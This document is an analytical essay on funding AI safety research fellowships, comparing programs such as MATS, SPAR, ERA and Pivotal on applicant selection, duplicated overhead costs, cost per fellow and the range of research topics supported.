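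A new program can limit the time that applying takes. Pivotal shortened its form for summer 2026 after concluding that application time was a significant burden for many people. ERA begins with a short application and asks for references only from people who pass the first round. yeedrag got an offer from ERA after spending about a sixth as much time on that application as on the one for MATS, and found that much of the general application for MATS could be reused elsewhere.

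Separate selections also favor people who can apply widely. In Peng and Garg's model, each additional application helps much more when selectors decide independently than when they share an evaluation. If people who apply to seven programs just have more free time than those who apply to one, some places will go to more persistent applicants instead of better ones. An engineer with a demanding job and two children may manage only one application. When selectors share an evaluation, the applicants who get in are more likely to get their first choice.

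Reviewing takes time too. At ten minutes per application, SPAR's 6,000 would take 1,000 hours, or two hours for each of its 500 places. Pivotal's 800 or so would take about 140 hours, or more than five hours per place. Żurek points out that programs with thousands of applicants can only give each one very little attention, which may lead to worse choices. Kairos has responded by automating much of its screening. Żurek found that people who run these programs are usually skeptical of using AI to review résumés, except to reject obvious mismatches, but they may not have much choice if applications keep doubling.

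Programs that decide independently will often make offers to the same person. In the example of 100 strong applicants with a 40% chance at each of three programs, the programs make 120 offers to 78 people, who must decline about 42 of those offers. yeedrag turned down an offer from ERA to join Astra, and withdrew from LASR Labs before the final interview. A program with a good waitlist can replace someone who declines in July, but a small program may struggle to, particularly if the replacement has to suit one mentor's project. Programs could reduce overlapping offers by sharing applications and referring applicants to each other.

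Programs can have unfilled places even when many people apply. Żurek found unfilled places in many research fellowships and in at least a few of the 15 to 20 programs that prepare people for governance work, and suggests that too few applicants to the governance programs may meet the basic requirements. Places could also stay empty because people withdraw late or because mentors would rather have no fellow than an unsuitable one.

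A funder needs to know which of these explanations applies before adding places. If ERA had five empty desks because applicants dropped out late, a better waitlist would fill them at almost no cost. If the desks were empty because nobody else met the standard, a new program in the same subject would probably have empty desks too, unless it recruited different people or accepted weaker applicants.

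### Whether the next fellow is much weaker

When a small program takes a fellow who would otherwise have gone to MATS, MATS can offer the place to someone on its waitlist. Suppose a new program has 25 fellows, ten of whom would have attended MATS. Displacement among fellows is 0.4, but if MATS refills those ten places, the field still gains 25 fellows. The loss is the difference in ability between the ten people MATS lost and their replacements. That difference also determines what a funder gets by enlarging MATS, because the new places would go to people on the same waitlist.

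People disagree about how large that difference is. Pessimists argue that a program that admits its best applicants first must fill any additional place with someone weaker, so the record of past fellows overstates what an additional fellow will achieve. Some critics believe the quality of MATS's cohorts has already declined as they have grown, with more people who are capable engineers and fewer who understand why advanced AI might be dangerous.

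Defenders of growth reply that MATS doesn't select fellows from a single ranked list. Mentors look for different things and seldom compete for the same person. An additional place may let MATS support another mentor whose first choice no one else had ranked. The weak correlation between streams' rankings and the central score supports this account.

Mentors' ratings also show no decline. The average stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 across four cohorts, and the share of fellows with high ratings stayed between about 25 and 35%. But mentors may judge fellows against what they have come to expect, and the mentors themselves changed. Fellows rated highly on one quality also tend to be rated highly on others, as if mentors were giving one overall grade. So the ratings would be a poor way to detect the change critics describe, in which fellows get better at engineering and worse at thinking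 about risk.

A rough calculation suggests that the next people on the list are only slightly weaker. Suppose again that the selection score explains 25% of the variation in ability. The 126 people with offers would then average about 1.0 standard deviation above the typical applicant, and the 63 on the waitlist about 0.73 above. The gap is about a quarter of a standard deviation, small enough that many people on the waitlist would outperform many of those with offers. It would double if the score measured ability perfectly, so a program with a less accurate selection process loses less by going further down its list.

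The calculation could still mislead if a few exceptional people produce most of the valuable research, which is roughly what Kairos assumes in its planning. If a program can recognize these people in advance, it will already have admitted them, and additional places will be worth far less than the average place. If it can't, the next 60 fellows will include some of them, just as the first 126 did.

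MATS could probably add about 60 places to a cohort without much loss if it had mentors for them, because at least one stream had already ranked every person on the waitlist. The evidence doesn't cover an increase of 200. Following near-miss applicants for a few years would answer this question much better than mentors' ratings can.

### Whether new programs find new people

Supporters of new programs argue that even a much bigger MATS would miss many capable people. Some can't relocate or work full-time, and others don't believe such a program is meant for them. A historian, a management consultant or an open-source programmer may never consider an AI safety fellowship until one advertises to people in their field.

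Research fellowships select heavily for research skills, so people who might run organizations or manage operations have had little chance of getting in. In April 2026, Kairos argued that the field was most short of such generalists, and it launched a separate residency for them. Expanding MATS's research streams would not have helped them. But a large fellowship can also choose to reach new groups, as MATS did with its founding and field-building track.

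Skeptics doubt that a new program's name and advertising have much effect on who applies. Someone who already worries about AI will probably apply to any program with a good reputation, such as MATS, whether or not it mentions her profession. A new program lacks that reputation. On this view, a new fellowship for economists would mostly attract economists who had already applied to GovAI or MATS.

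The recent surge in applications gives the skeptics some support. SPAR's applications more than doubled in six months because of events outside the fellowships. Many applicants told Kairos that recent events had prompted their interest, including news about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. If the news is already bringing in new people, existing programs may have all the applicants they can use. Still, the people who apply to SPAR because of the news may be much like those who applied before.

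The skeptics also point to the shortage of jobs. If fellows can't find work in AI safety when they finish, many will leave the field and lose much of what they learned. Clay's figure of 80% does little to answer this concern, because the data are from summer 2025, and Żurek expected at least 2,000 people to complete fellowships in 2026 alone. Kairos has identified about 80 people who moved into full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after taking part in its programs. It calls that a conservative count, but SPAR alone now accepts several times as many people in a single round.

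A shortage of jobs is just as much an argument against enlarging MATS, since its additional fellows would be looking for the same work. Fellowship places should instead be chosen by the jobs they lead to. Żurek concluded that new research programs would still be valuable if they recruited more senior people or trained fellows for positions that organizations struggled to fill. By that standard, there is a much stronger case for a fellowship for experienced security engineers than for another one for computer science students, whoever runs it.

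After a program's first application round, a funder can test the claim that it reaches new people. The program should ask every applicant which other AI safety programs they have applied to in the past two years, and make clear that the answer won't affect the decision. It should then compare the answers of all applicants with those of the people it accepts. If people who haven't applied elsewhere make up 60% of applicants but only 10% of fellows, the advertising reached new people, but the selection gave most of the places to people who were already applying to other programs.

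## Working out what duplicated overhead costs

Even if a new program finds its own mentors and fellows, it still needs a director, accounting and an application system. MATS already has all of these, which is the usual argument for expanding it instead. The strength of that argument depends on how much of a program's spending stays the same when its cohort grows.

### Fixed costs and costs per fellow

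Fixed costs include leadership, accounts, application software, legal work and most outreach. Visa costs are partly fixed. Legal advice on which visa fellows need costs about the same for five people as for 50, but each application has its own fee. The costs that rise with each fellow are the stipend, housing, compute, a desk and a share of a research manager's time.

If a program spends F a year on fixed costs and v on each of its n fellows that year, then

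average cost = v + F/n.

Now divide the same n fellows equally among k programs, each with its own fixed cost F. Each program has n/k fellows, so the average cost becomes v + kF/n. Splitting has added

(k − 1)F/n per fellow.

Suppose F is $600,000. One program of 100 fellows spends $6,000 per fellow on fixed costs, while five programs of 20 spend $30,000 per fellow. The difference is $24,000 per fellow, or $2.4 million in all. If v is $30,000, that money would pay for 80 more places at the single program.

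Because F is a yearly cost, n has to count all the fellows in a year. A program that runs three cohorts of 20 a year spreads its fixed costs over 60 fellows, so the fixed cost per fellow is $10,000 instead of $30,000.

Funders rarely choose between founding one program and founding five. MATS, Pivotal and ERA already exist, so another place at any of them costs only v, at least until the program outgrows its offices and staff. The formula is therefore an argument against founding new programs, but only a weak one against enlarging small existing ones.

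### How large fixed costs are in practice

The assumed $600,000 is close to what MATS spent on management in 2024. Siviq, a website that republishes nonprofits' tax filings, lists $710,608 in management spending that year, out of a total of $2,926,442.

Management spending only approximates fixed cost. MATS's two co-executive directors earned $236,429 between them, and the filing lists 69% of this as program spending, even though MATS would need directors whatever the size of its cohort. But some management spending grows with the number of fellows. The filing also leaves out part of the program's cost. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* records another $2,381,609 awarded in May 2024 to a separate organization that helped run MATS.

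Accounting, legal fees and information technology cost MATS $57,759, or 2% of its spending, according to the filing, while pay and benefits came to 44%. Duplicating these services is therefore cheap, and most of the expense of a second organization is paying the people who lead it.

A small program can manage with far fewer of those people. An earlier AI Safety Camp budget included $126,000 for three organizers over six months, $2,000 for software and $185,000 for participants' stipends. The organizers and software were fixed costs totaling $128,000, or $800 for each of about 160 participants, and stipends came to about $1,160 each. If F were $128,000 in the illustration above, splitting one program into five would add about $5,100 per fellow instead of $24,000.

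A residential program would cost more than the camp, which is online and needs no building or anyone to run one. Kairos advertises base salaries of $140,000 to $195,000 for people who lead its programs and $105,000 to $145,000 for generalists, with higher pay in expensive cities. One of each would cost $245,000 to $340,000 a year before taxes and benefits. At $300,000 per program, five programs would cost $12,000 more per fellow than one. That is still a lot of money, but for small residential programs it is probably a better guess than $24,000.

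### What another place at MATS costs

In late 2025, Kidd said that each additional MATS fellow costs $40,800. MATS was then supporting 100 fellows twice a year and wanted to expand its winter and summer cohorts to 120, so the figure is best read as the cost per place of adding about 20 places to a cohort, or $816,000 in total. It is little help in estimating the cost of 200 more places, which might need another building and layer of managers.

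Kidd's figure may also be out of date. The winter 2027 stipend is about $17,700 for twelve weeks. A technical fellow who used the full compute allowance of $16,000 a month would spend another $44,000, which is more than Kidd's entire figure. Either few fellows come near the limit or an additional place now costs more than it did.

MATS's grants can't be used to check the number, because they don't show what MATS spent on its fellows. According to Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research — General Support*, Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, recommended $23,648,000 over two years in May 2025. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists a payment of $11,823,980 that July, almost exactly half. Divided among 200 fellows a year, half the grant is about $59,000 per fellow. MATS's cash donations from all sources in 2025 total $20.9 million, or about $104,000 per fellow. Neither figure is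 an average cost, because MATS can save some of what it receives, as it did in 2024, when it took in $6.3 million and spent less than half. General support can also pay for other programs, such as the one- to two-year residency for senior researchers that Kidd hoped to launch.

The same mistake is easier to spot with Kairos, whose $50 million for two years pays for university groups, workshops, a residency and an incubator for new organizations as well as SPAR. Dividing all of it among SPAR's roughly 1,000 mentees a year gives $25,000 per mentee, which has almost nothing to do with the cost of SPAR.

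### What places cost elsewhere

ERA, Pivotal and LASR Labs publish less about their costs than MATS does, so the best evidence is again the grants they received. Open Philanthropy's *ERA AI Fellowships 2025* describes a grant of £1,876,458 (about $2.34 million) for two fellowships and a conference. Good Ventures' *Pivotal Research — Research Fellowships* lists £686,000 (about $866,000) for Pivotal's fellowships in November 2024, and Open Philanthropy's *LASR Labs Fellowship Program* lists £230,010 (about $289,000).

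LASR Labs has also had support through Arcadia Impact, a London charity. Open Philanthropy's *Arcadia Impact EA and AI Group Support in London* describes a £1,256,600 grant for an office, local groups and LASR Labs, with no breakdown. A funder would have to ask Arcadia how much of its rent and staff time goes to the fellowship.

The Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, a newer program, ran in Cape Town from January to April 2026. Manifund's crowdfunding page for it, *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, gives a full cost breakdown. It lists a cost of about $20,500 per fellow, with 46% going to stipends, 10% to accommodation and 9% to research managers.

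| Program | Approximate cost per place | How the figure was reached |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | $40,800 | Kidd's estimate for one additional fellow |
| ERA | $45,000 | Grant divided by 52 fellows, assuming two cohorts of 26; includes a conference |
| Pivotal | $24,000 | Grant divided by 36 fellows, assuming two cohorts of 18 |
| LASR Labs | $14,000–19,000 | Grant divided by 15–20 fellows, assuming one cohort; omits support through Arcadia |
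| Cape Town | $20,500 | Organizers' budget for one fellow |
| AI Safety Camp | $2,000 | Planned budget divided by 160 participants; online |

This table is not a sound basis for ranking the programs because the MATS figure is a marginal cost, which leaves out most fixed costs, while the ERA figure is closer to an average cost, which includes them. To compare ERA's expansion with MATS's, a funder needs to know what ERA would spend on its 27th fellow, which must be less than $45,000 if the grant paid for any leadership.

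Pivotal Research's terms show roughly what an additional fellow costs a small program. Its *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* offers a stipend of £6,000 to £8,000, £2,000 for accommodation and at least £2,500 for compute. These add up to £10,500 to £12,500, or roughly $13,000 to $16,000. Meals, travel, a desk and a research manager would add to this, and the program lasts nine weeks, compared with twelve at MATS. Even so, the cheapest way to add a residential place in London may well be to add it to an existing program.

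Extensions make the figures harder to compare. About 70% of recent Pivotal fellows continued for up to six more months with full funding. Six months of support can easily cost more than the original nine weeks, so a funder should ask whether a quoted cost per fellow includes the extension.

The Cape Town budget is also incomplete, with a line for research managers and 4% for other overhead but nothing labeled as pay for the director. AI Safety South Africa, the nonprofit that ran the fellowship, had separately received $117,000 from Open Philanthropy for general support, which may have covered that salary. If the fellowship had used all of that money, a cohort of 15 would have cost another $7,800 per fellow. The total per fellow would still be well below MATS's marginal cost, mainly because living in Cape Town costs less and the stipend is smaller, at about $9,400, a little over half of what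 MATS pays.

The claim that one program is cheaper depends on v being the same everywhere, but v varies between programs. In a program of 20 fellows, fixed costs of $300,000 come to $15,000 per fellow. If the program's other spending per fellow is $20,000 lower than that of MATS, its total cost per fellow is still lower, although part of that saving comes from paying fellows less.

### Why a remote place looks so cheap

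AI Safety Camp's $2,000 is about a twentieth of MATS's $40,800. Most of the difference comes from the camp being online, not from efficient management. Participants live at home and can keep their jobs, so the camp doesn't have to pay for beds, meals or three months of lost income.

Camp participants also do fewer hours of research. Over twelve weeks, a MATS fellow works about 480 hours, at a cost of $85 an hour. If a camp participant worked ten hours a week for the same period, the camp would cost about $16 an hour. The camp is still much cheaper, but an hour at MATS comes with a better-known mentor, a research manager and more computing power.

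Dividing a program's cost by its results instead of its places avoids some of these problems. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which the camp commissioned, estimated the cost of each new researcher who would not otherwise have joined the field. Arb tracked 101 attendees of three earlier camps and found that 21 later published on AI or AI safety for the first time, not counting work from the camp itself. After Arb removed those who already had research experience in AI or related fields, eight people remained (7.9% of the 101) who had plausibly changed direction because of the camp.

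From this, Arb estimated that 5 to 10% of future participants would become new researchers. The camp's proposed budgets ran from $60,000 to $300,000 a year for about 100 participants, so each new researcher could cost from $6,000 to $60,000. Arb's headline range of $12,000 to $30,000 combines the low budget with the low rate and the high budget with the high rate. At a rate of 7.9%, each new researcher would cost about $7,600 on the low budget and $38,000 on the high one. Most of the uncertainty is therefore about whether the camp pays stipends, and Arb couldn't link stipends to the number of researchers produced.

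MATS costs $40,800 a place, so its cost per new researcher would be above $30,000 even if none of its fellows would have entered the field without it. That doesn't show that the camp is a better use of money, because MATS mostly tries to speed up people who might have become safety researchers anyway, and Arb's measure leaves out that benefit. Under the same measure, someone with one modest paper also counts as much as someone who goes on to found a research organization.

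### When growth makes places more expensive

The formula treats F as a constant, but a growing program eventually has to hire another manager or rent another office. Its costs then jump, and the average cost per fellow can rise even though there are more fellows.

AI Safety Camp's plans for its eleventh edition show such a jump on a small scale. In *Funding Case*, Remmelt, Linsefors and Kralisch (2024) asked for $40,000 to run 25 projects with two organizers, or $70,000 to run 35 with a third. Counting about $21,000 left over from earlier camps, the budget came to about $2,440 per project for 25 projects and $2,600 for 35. The camp was already small enough for two people to run, so growing would not have lowered its cost per project. Each organizer could handle about 12 projects, so adding ten more meant paying a third salary.

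Kairos is going through a much larger version of this. In 2026 it grew from three employees to 12 and planned to reach 18 by the end of the year. It is setting up an operations team, giving each main program its own staff and rebuilding its internal systems to handle more participants. At Kairos's lowest advertised base salary, the nine new employees would cost at least $945,000 a year.

Some of this spending will improve the programs, since SPAR's mentees have had little support. But an operations team mostly serves other employees, and a staff of three didn't need one. One reader of the Kairos announcement warned that organizations can become impossible to steer if they grow too quickly, and advised Kairos to be ready to let people go. Another worried that it was starting too many things at once. These are opinions, not evidence of trouble at Kairos. But the risk they describe, that senior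 staff will spend their time managing each other instead of improving the fellowship, is hard to see in a budget.

A flagship that opens in a second country duplicates some of the overhead it was supposed to save, although it doesn't need a second executive director. In 2024, MATS spent $133,191 on a European office with two employees. It now has a separate British company, which needs its own accounts and legal filings.

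### When a small program closes early

A new program has to spend money before its first fellow arrives. Suppose it spends $300,000 on setup and then takes 20 fellows per cohort. If it runs six cohorts, the setup costs $2,500 per fellow. If it closes after one, the setup costs $15,000 per fellow, and the funder gets little beyond what those 20 people learned.

Even established programs risk closure. AI Safety Camp had run for years when its organizers announced, early in a camp with 130 participants, that they were running out of personal savings and would have to move on unless donors helped. They pointed out that a program is hard to restart once its organizers have left. The website and application forms would have survived, but the camp would have lost the organizers' knowledge of how to run it.

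The camp survived, and in *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen later sought funding for another round, with a minimum of $20,000 and a goal of $90,000. Raising money every year is itself a fixed cost, because it takes organizers' time away from supporting participants. A two-year grant to a small program can therefore be better value than two one-year grants of the same total size. MATS and Kairos already have that security, though both depend heavily on the same funder.

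### What programs can share

Many separate programs avoid duplicating some overhead by using a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives their grants, keeps their accounts and provides their legal status. MATS began this way, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) sponsored it until 2024. BERI also received part of a $380,800 award for a summer fellowship at the University of Chicago, according to Good Ventures' *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2025)*.

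A sponsor replaces fixed overhead costs with a fee set as a percentage of the budget, which helps small programs most. The Cape Town fellowship set aside 8% of its budget for sponsorship, or about $25,000 for a cohort of 15. MATS's accounting, legal and technology costs of $57,759 equal 8% of a budget of about $720,000, so a smaller program with similar costs would save money by paying the fee. At MATS's 2024 spending, the fee would have been $234,000, so it made sense for MATS to leave its sponsor. The break-even budget is probably higher, since an independent charity also needs employees to deal with its accountants and lawyers.

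Offices are easy to share as well. Pivotal and LASR Labs both work from the London Initiative for Safe AI, so neither has to rent and furnish a building that would stand empty between cohorts.

The Cape Town fellowship went further and divided up most of the work. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* describes how the foundation provided funding and research oversight, AI Safety South Africa led the project, and the program followed a method that PIBBSS had developed for its own fellowship. Lambda, a cloud company, supplied the computing. No partner had to build a whole fellowship alone, but the staff time they spent reaching agreement with each other won't appear in the cost per fellow.

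Separate programs can't eliminate their largest fixed cost, leadership, by sharing it. Two programs with the same director, admissions team and research managers would save a lot of money, but they would no longer be separate in any way that matters to applicants.

### Warning signs in a budget

A funder can estimate F and v by asking a program for budgets for two cohort sizes. Suppose 20 fellows would cost $900,000 and 25 would cost $1,025,000. The five additional fellows cost $125,000, so v is $25,000 and F is $400,000. A third budget, for 40 fellows, is also worth requesting. If F and v stayed the same, it would be $1.4 million. If the program asks for $1.7 million, growth has added $300,000 of overhead, and the program should be able to say which people or buildings that pays for.

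The clearest sign of trouble at a large program is staff spending that grows faster than the number of fellows for two years running. One such year may only mean that the program hired ahead of a bigger cohort. Other signs are a new site with a full staff but no date for its first cohort, and a quoted marginal cost that stays the same while total spending per fellow keeps rising. A program that already has enough money for its next cohort may not need more to enlarge it, though large reserves aren't a problem in themselves.

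A funder should look first at how much of a small program's budget would remain if the cohort were halved. In the example above, fixed costs take 44% of the budget for 20 fellows, which is hard to justify unless the program plans to grow or reaches people nobody else does. A very low fixed share can be just as worrying. If the budget includes no salary for the director, somebody else is paying it or the director is working for nothing, and either arrangement could end. The funder should also check whether the forecast depends on a cohort size the program has never filled, and whether the program can afford to keep its staff between cohorts.

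## Comparing the range of research each arrangement supports

Two programs can cost the same per fellow and still differ greatly in what their fellows study. Nobody knows which kinds of AI safety research will matter most, so a funder has good reason to support several. Whether ten programs cover more subjects than one depends on who chooses the research.

### Who decides what fellows study

Funders choose programs, program leaders choose mentors, and mentors choose fellows. Any of these choices can exclude a subject. MATS leaves most decisions about individual projects to its mentors. According to yeedrag, applicants either propose a project in the application or discuss one with the mentor after getting in. But MATS's leaders select the mentors beforehand, and if they reject everyone who works on a subject, no fellow will study it at MATS, however many streams there are.

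One critic of MATS has argued that even mentors who do good research don't necessarily know what the field needs most. If so, leaders or funders have a reason to pick some subjects themselves and then look for mentors.

Some smaller programs give fellows more say in what they research. GovAI's *DC Fall Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2026) explains that fellows research a governance question of their choice. ERA plans projects with its fellows, so it influences its research largely through the people it admits. ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* lists an engineer from the defense and semiconductor industries who studied how to govern the chips that AI depends on. A program that starts from its mentors' projects would have needed a mentor with the same interest to support this work.

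Fellows in Anthropic's program work on safety questions that the company chooses from among its highest priorities. The areas include mechanistic interpretability (working out how a model computes its answers), AI security, and model welfare (whether AI systems have interests that deserve protection), which is a wide range for one employer. But Anthropic is unlikely to choose a question it has little reason to pursue, such as how a regulator should inspect the company.

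A flagship can therefore support very different kinds of research. MATS's *Dan Murfet, Jesse Hoogland* describes a stream on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models learn. Its projects include both experiments and proofs, and its mentors welcome physicists and biologists who know only a little of the theory. An organization devoted only to this subject might never fill a cohort, but MATS needs only two mentors and a few fellows to run the stream.

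Ten separate programs can all support much the same research. By one rough estimate, more than 80% of full-time AI safety researchers do empirical work, meaning experiments on AI models. If ten programs each recruit a typical sample of the field's researchers as mentors, all ten will mostly support empirical work.

Even a program designed to be different may support research on subjects that are already popular. PIBBSS recruits from other disciplines, yet the research it highlighted from its 2024 fellowship included advances in mechanistic interpretability, which was already very popular. A physicist may approach interpretability differently from a software engineer, so this work could still add variety, but a funder would have to read it to find out.

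### Comparing projects across programs

*AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Pranjal Garg, December 2026) compares what MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp offer. Garg, who had been applying to such programs, collected projects and mentor streams from their public lists and labeled each with research themes to see which areas the field prioritizes when it trains new researchers.

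This method works well for finding subjects that several programs neglect, but public lists contain what mentors offered before the program began, and a project may change or never find a fellow. A MATS stream can lead to several projects, while a SPAR project is usually a single piece of work, so counting each as one entry gives MATS too little weight. SPAR also has so many projects that it could easily dominate a combined total.

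ERA and GovAI have no such list. Both do a lot of governance research, so a comparison without them probably understates governance. The labels also depend on judgment. A project that uses interpretability to detect deception could count as interpretability, deception or both. A second person could label a sample of the projects independently to show how much this matters.

### The effective number of themes

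Counting the themes at a program can be misleading. If 91 of 100 fellows study interpretability and the other nine each study something different, the program covers ten themes, but almost all its fellows work on one. A better measure is

effective number of themes = 1/Σp²,

where p is each theme's share of projects. To calculate it, square each share, add up the squares and divide 1 by the total. Ten equally common themes give 10. The lopsided program gives only 1.2. If a project has two themes, it should count as half a project for each, so that the shares add up to 1.

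Kidd has given shares for MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort, though they are shares of fellows instead of projects.

| Theme | Share (p) | p² |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.44 | 0.1936 |
| Evaluations and demonstrations of what models can do | 0.18 | 0.0324 |
| Oversight and control of AI systems | 0.17 | 0.0289 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of goal-directed systems) | 0.08 | 0.0064 |
| Formal verification (proving that software meets a specification) | 0.03 | 0.0009 |
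| Everything else, treated as one theme | 0.10 | 0.0100 |
| **Total** | **1.00** | **0.2722** |

The effective number is 1/0.2722, or about 3.7. Treating everything else as many tiny themes would raise it to 3.8. So although the cohort covered at least six themes, it was about as varied as one divided equally among fewer than four.

Suppose a cohort of 100 has these shares and a funder pays for 20 more fellows. For illustration, assume none of the original 100 works on governance.

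| What the 20 additional fellows study | Effective number of themes |
|---|---|
| The same mix as the first 100 | 3.7 |
| Interpretability only | 2.9 |
| Governance only | 4.6 |

These results hold whether the additional fellows join MATS or a separate program. A new interpretability fellowship would make the field less varied, while a governance track at MATS would make it more varied. A funder who wants varied research should therefore consider what the new fellows will study before who will run the program.

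The measure also depends on how finely someone divides the themes. Splitting interpretability into two equal themes would raise the effective number for the original cohort from 3.7 to 5.7, though no fellow had changed projects. Two programs are comparable only if the same person labels both with the same list of themes.

A higher number isn't always better, either. If interpretability is by far the most promising subject, 44% may be too little. The measure also leaves out variety within a theme, where two mentors may disagree completely about which methods work.

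### The case for specialized programs

Specialized programs may respond to a neglected subject before a flagship does. Governance is the clearest example. In 2024, ERA planned for two-thirds of its fellows to work on governance or technical governance, which covers technical questions that matter for policy. A critic who works in AI policy compared this with MATS, where fellows in a survey were most interested in working at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The critic thought MATS was moving too slowly toward governance and should consider a mix closer to ERA's.

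Kidd replied that most fellows were working on subjects in which those companies had leading teams, so fellows naturally wanted to work there. The critic answered that people could also be choosing those subjects because they wanted jobs at the companies. On this view, fellows' interests result partly from whom MATS recruits, so those interests can't justify its choice of mentors.

Kidd also pointed out that MATS had long supported work useful to policymakers, such as tests of dangerous capabilities, and said that a shortage of willing governance mentors was holding back a larger change. This is a fair defense of MATS's leaders, but it also suggests that ERA could do something in 2024 that MATS could not, and a funder who wanted governance research that year would have done better to pay ERA.

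The Generator Residency is a newer example. It is for generalists such as program managers and chiefs of staff. Kairos launched it with Constellation, the Berkeley center that hosts Astra, and planned to run it for 15 to 30 people from June 15 to August 28, 2026. Residents would spend the first few weeks pitching their own projects, then carry them out with mentors from organizations such as Redwood Research and METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

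Kairos contrasted the 2,000 or more research fellows expected in 2026, in about 20 programs, with around 300 people in about seven programs for non-research roles. This comparison is weaker than it looks because Kairos also estimated that a few thousand people work as AI safety researchers and a few hundred in other roles, so training places are split in roughly the same way as jobs.

The evidence from hiring is more convincing. Kairos reported that research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies often attract no more than five, even when hundreds apply. It based this on its own hiring and conversations with about 30 senior leaders. These are still anecdotes from an organization that was launching a program to solve this shortage, and Kairos didn't name the employers. A funder could check the claim by asking five organizations how many qualified people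 applied for their last operations job.

Some people in the field doubt that generalists need separate training. One experienced hiring manager would rather teach a researcher to manage people than teach a manager enough about the research to set priorities. This makes sense for leading a technical team but is less persuasive for running a fellowship or raising money. Kairos says research fellowships seldom produce people for such roles.

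By November, cleverhack's directory listed two programs that had come out of the residency: M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, and the Longitude DC Intensive, for technical people moving into policy. It's too early to know how well either works, but both serve groups that research fellowships often miss.

### What a flagship can do instead

MATS can also widen its range by choosing mentors for variety or by adding tracks, as it did with biosecurity and founding in autumn 2026. For that cohort, it also encouraged applications from policy professionals with experience in subjects such as nuclear policy and US-China relations.

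The new founding track began about three months after the Generator Residency did. If MATS can respond that quickly, a funder gains little time by creating a separate organization. MATS may have been quicker this time because founders and organizers were easier to recruit as mentors than governance researchers had been. It may also have learned from the earlier criticism.

Other established programs can do the same. GovAI's summer 2027 fellowship in London includes a track for people who work in communications, policy, operations and program management. This lets GovAI train generalists without anyone starting another organization.

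A new track can be too small to make much difference, though. A track with five of 120 fellows is only 4% of the cohort. A funder should ask how many places the track will have, who chooses its mentors, and whether it will continue if its first applicants are weak. A large program's leaders can quietly drop a track and give its places to other tracks. Leaders of a specialized program have a stronger reason to keep trying, but they may also keep defending their subject after it is no longer neglected.

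### Would separate programs produce deeper research?

Critics also complain that fellowships encourage shallow research, whatever the subject. One MATS mentor thought a large majority of the projects at a recent poster session were fairly shallow, with few heading toward deep scientific work. The mentor had once spent a three-month internship mostly thinking about AI safety. It produced only some blog posts, but the mentor believed it had encouraged deeper thinking later.

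The mentor blamed incentives as well as the short time. Even if a mentor wants a fellow to spend three months thinking, a finished project will probably do more for the fellow's career. Employers can assess a paper much more easily than improved judgment.

Dividing MATS into smaller programs would not remove either cause. Pivotal and ERA are shorter than MATS's winter program, and LASR Labs requires a paper from every team. Separate programs might make the problem worse, because each needs results to show funders and applicants. Anthropic, for example, tells applicants that over 65% of its fellows have published work from their fellowship.

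A separate program would help if it had different rules, such as admitting people for their ability to develop an argument and accepting a careful account of a failed idea as a good result. There seems to be some demand for this. One person with no coding skills looked for a MATS mentor who would let a fellow read, write and think until a worthwhile thesis emerged, but found that most mentors wanted to test specific hypotheses. Someone else suggested PIBBSS.

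But the change doesn't require a new program. For a later MATS cohort, the mentor who criticized the posters selected fellows who seemed happy to spend the whole period thinking without feeling much pressure to produce anything. If this works, other streams could copy it.

MATS has also begun to give researchers more time for their work. According to cleverhack, its Residency pays up to 30 researchers a year to pursue their own long-term research for 6 to 24 months. Salaries start at $155,000 a year, which is nearly the cost of four additional fellowship places by Kidd's estimate. A funder who believes that shallow work is the field's main problem should consider paying for one such researcher, at MATS or elsewhere, instead of four more fellows.

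### One funder behind several programs

Coefficient Giving is a main funder of both MATS and Kairos, which runs SPAR, so MATS and SPAR are less independent than their separate staff and mentors suggest. Its funding of Kairos goes back to at least October 2024, when it granted $886,285 for work with university AI safety groups, according to Longterm Wiki's *Kairos Project* (2026).

That grant came from the funder's Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building work. So did a grant to SPAR, according to Longterm Wiki's *Supervised Program for Alignment Research*, and Open Philanthropy listed ERA's 2025 fellowship grant under the same heading. The same grantmakers may well have compared these programs.

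Coefficient Giving's large grant to MATS was for general support, and MATS's leaders still pick the mentors. But a program's leaders will usually need another grant in a year or two, so they have a reason to favor subjects their main funder likes, even if nobody asks them to. One critic of MATS believes that funding has favored the kind of research AI companies can do, and that this has attracted more people who want to work for those companies.

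Depending on one funder also means that several programs could lose their money at once. Suppose three programs each have a 10% chance of losing their main grant in a given year. The chance that all three lose their grants is 0.1% if three funders decide independently, but 10% if one funder makes a single decision for all three. Creating more organizations doesn't reduce this risk unless some of them can survive without that funder.

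A shared funder can compare programs' plans, notice that three of them want to start the same track, and pay for something else. Separate funders might all support the popular subject. *Concentration of Danish research funding on individual researchers and research topics* (Madsen and Aagaard, 2020) found that money in Denmark went disproportionately to a small group of researchers and a few topics, even though the country has both public and private funders. It suggested that funders' overlapping priorities and lack of coordination were partly responsible. Denmark's research system is very different from a small field of fellowships, but the example is a reason not to assume that more funders will mean more variety.

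The formula for themes also works for donors. If a program gets 80% of its money from one donor and 5% from each of four others, its effective number of donors is 1.5. A small donation from a new donor helps pay for places in such a program but hardly reduces its dependence on the main donor. To make the field more independent, the new donor could support a good program that Coefficient Giving has declined to fund. The donor would first need to find out why it declined, since the reason may have been poor management rather than an unfashionable subject.

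### What studies of research grants can add

Science funders have long argued about whether to give large grants to a few researchers or small grants to many. *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviewed 92 publications and found that most favored spreading money more widely. Supporters of large grants pointed to expensive equipment, lower administrative costs and the benefits of giving the best scientists more resources. Supporters of small grants replied, among other things, that reviewers can't reliably identify the most promising projects.

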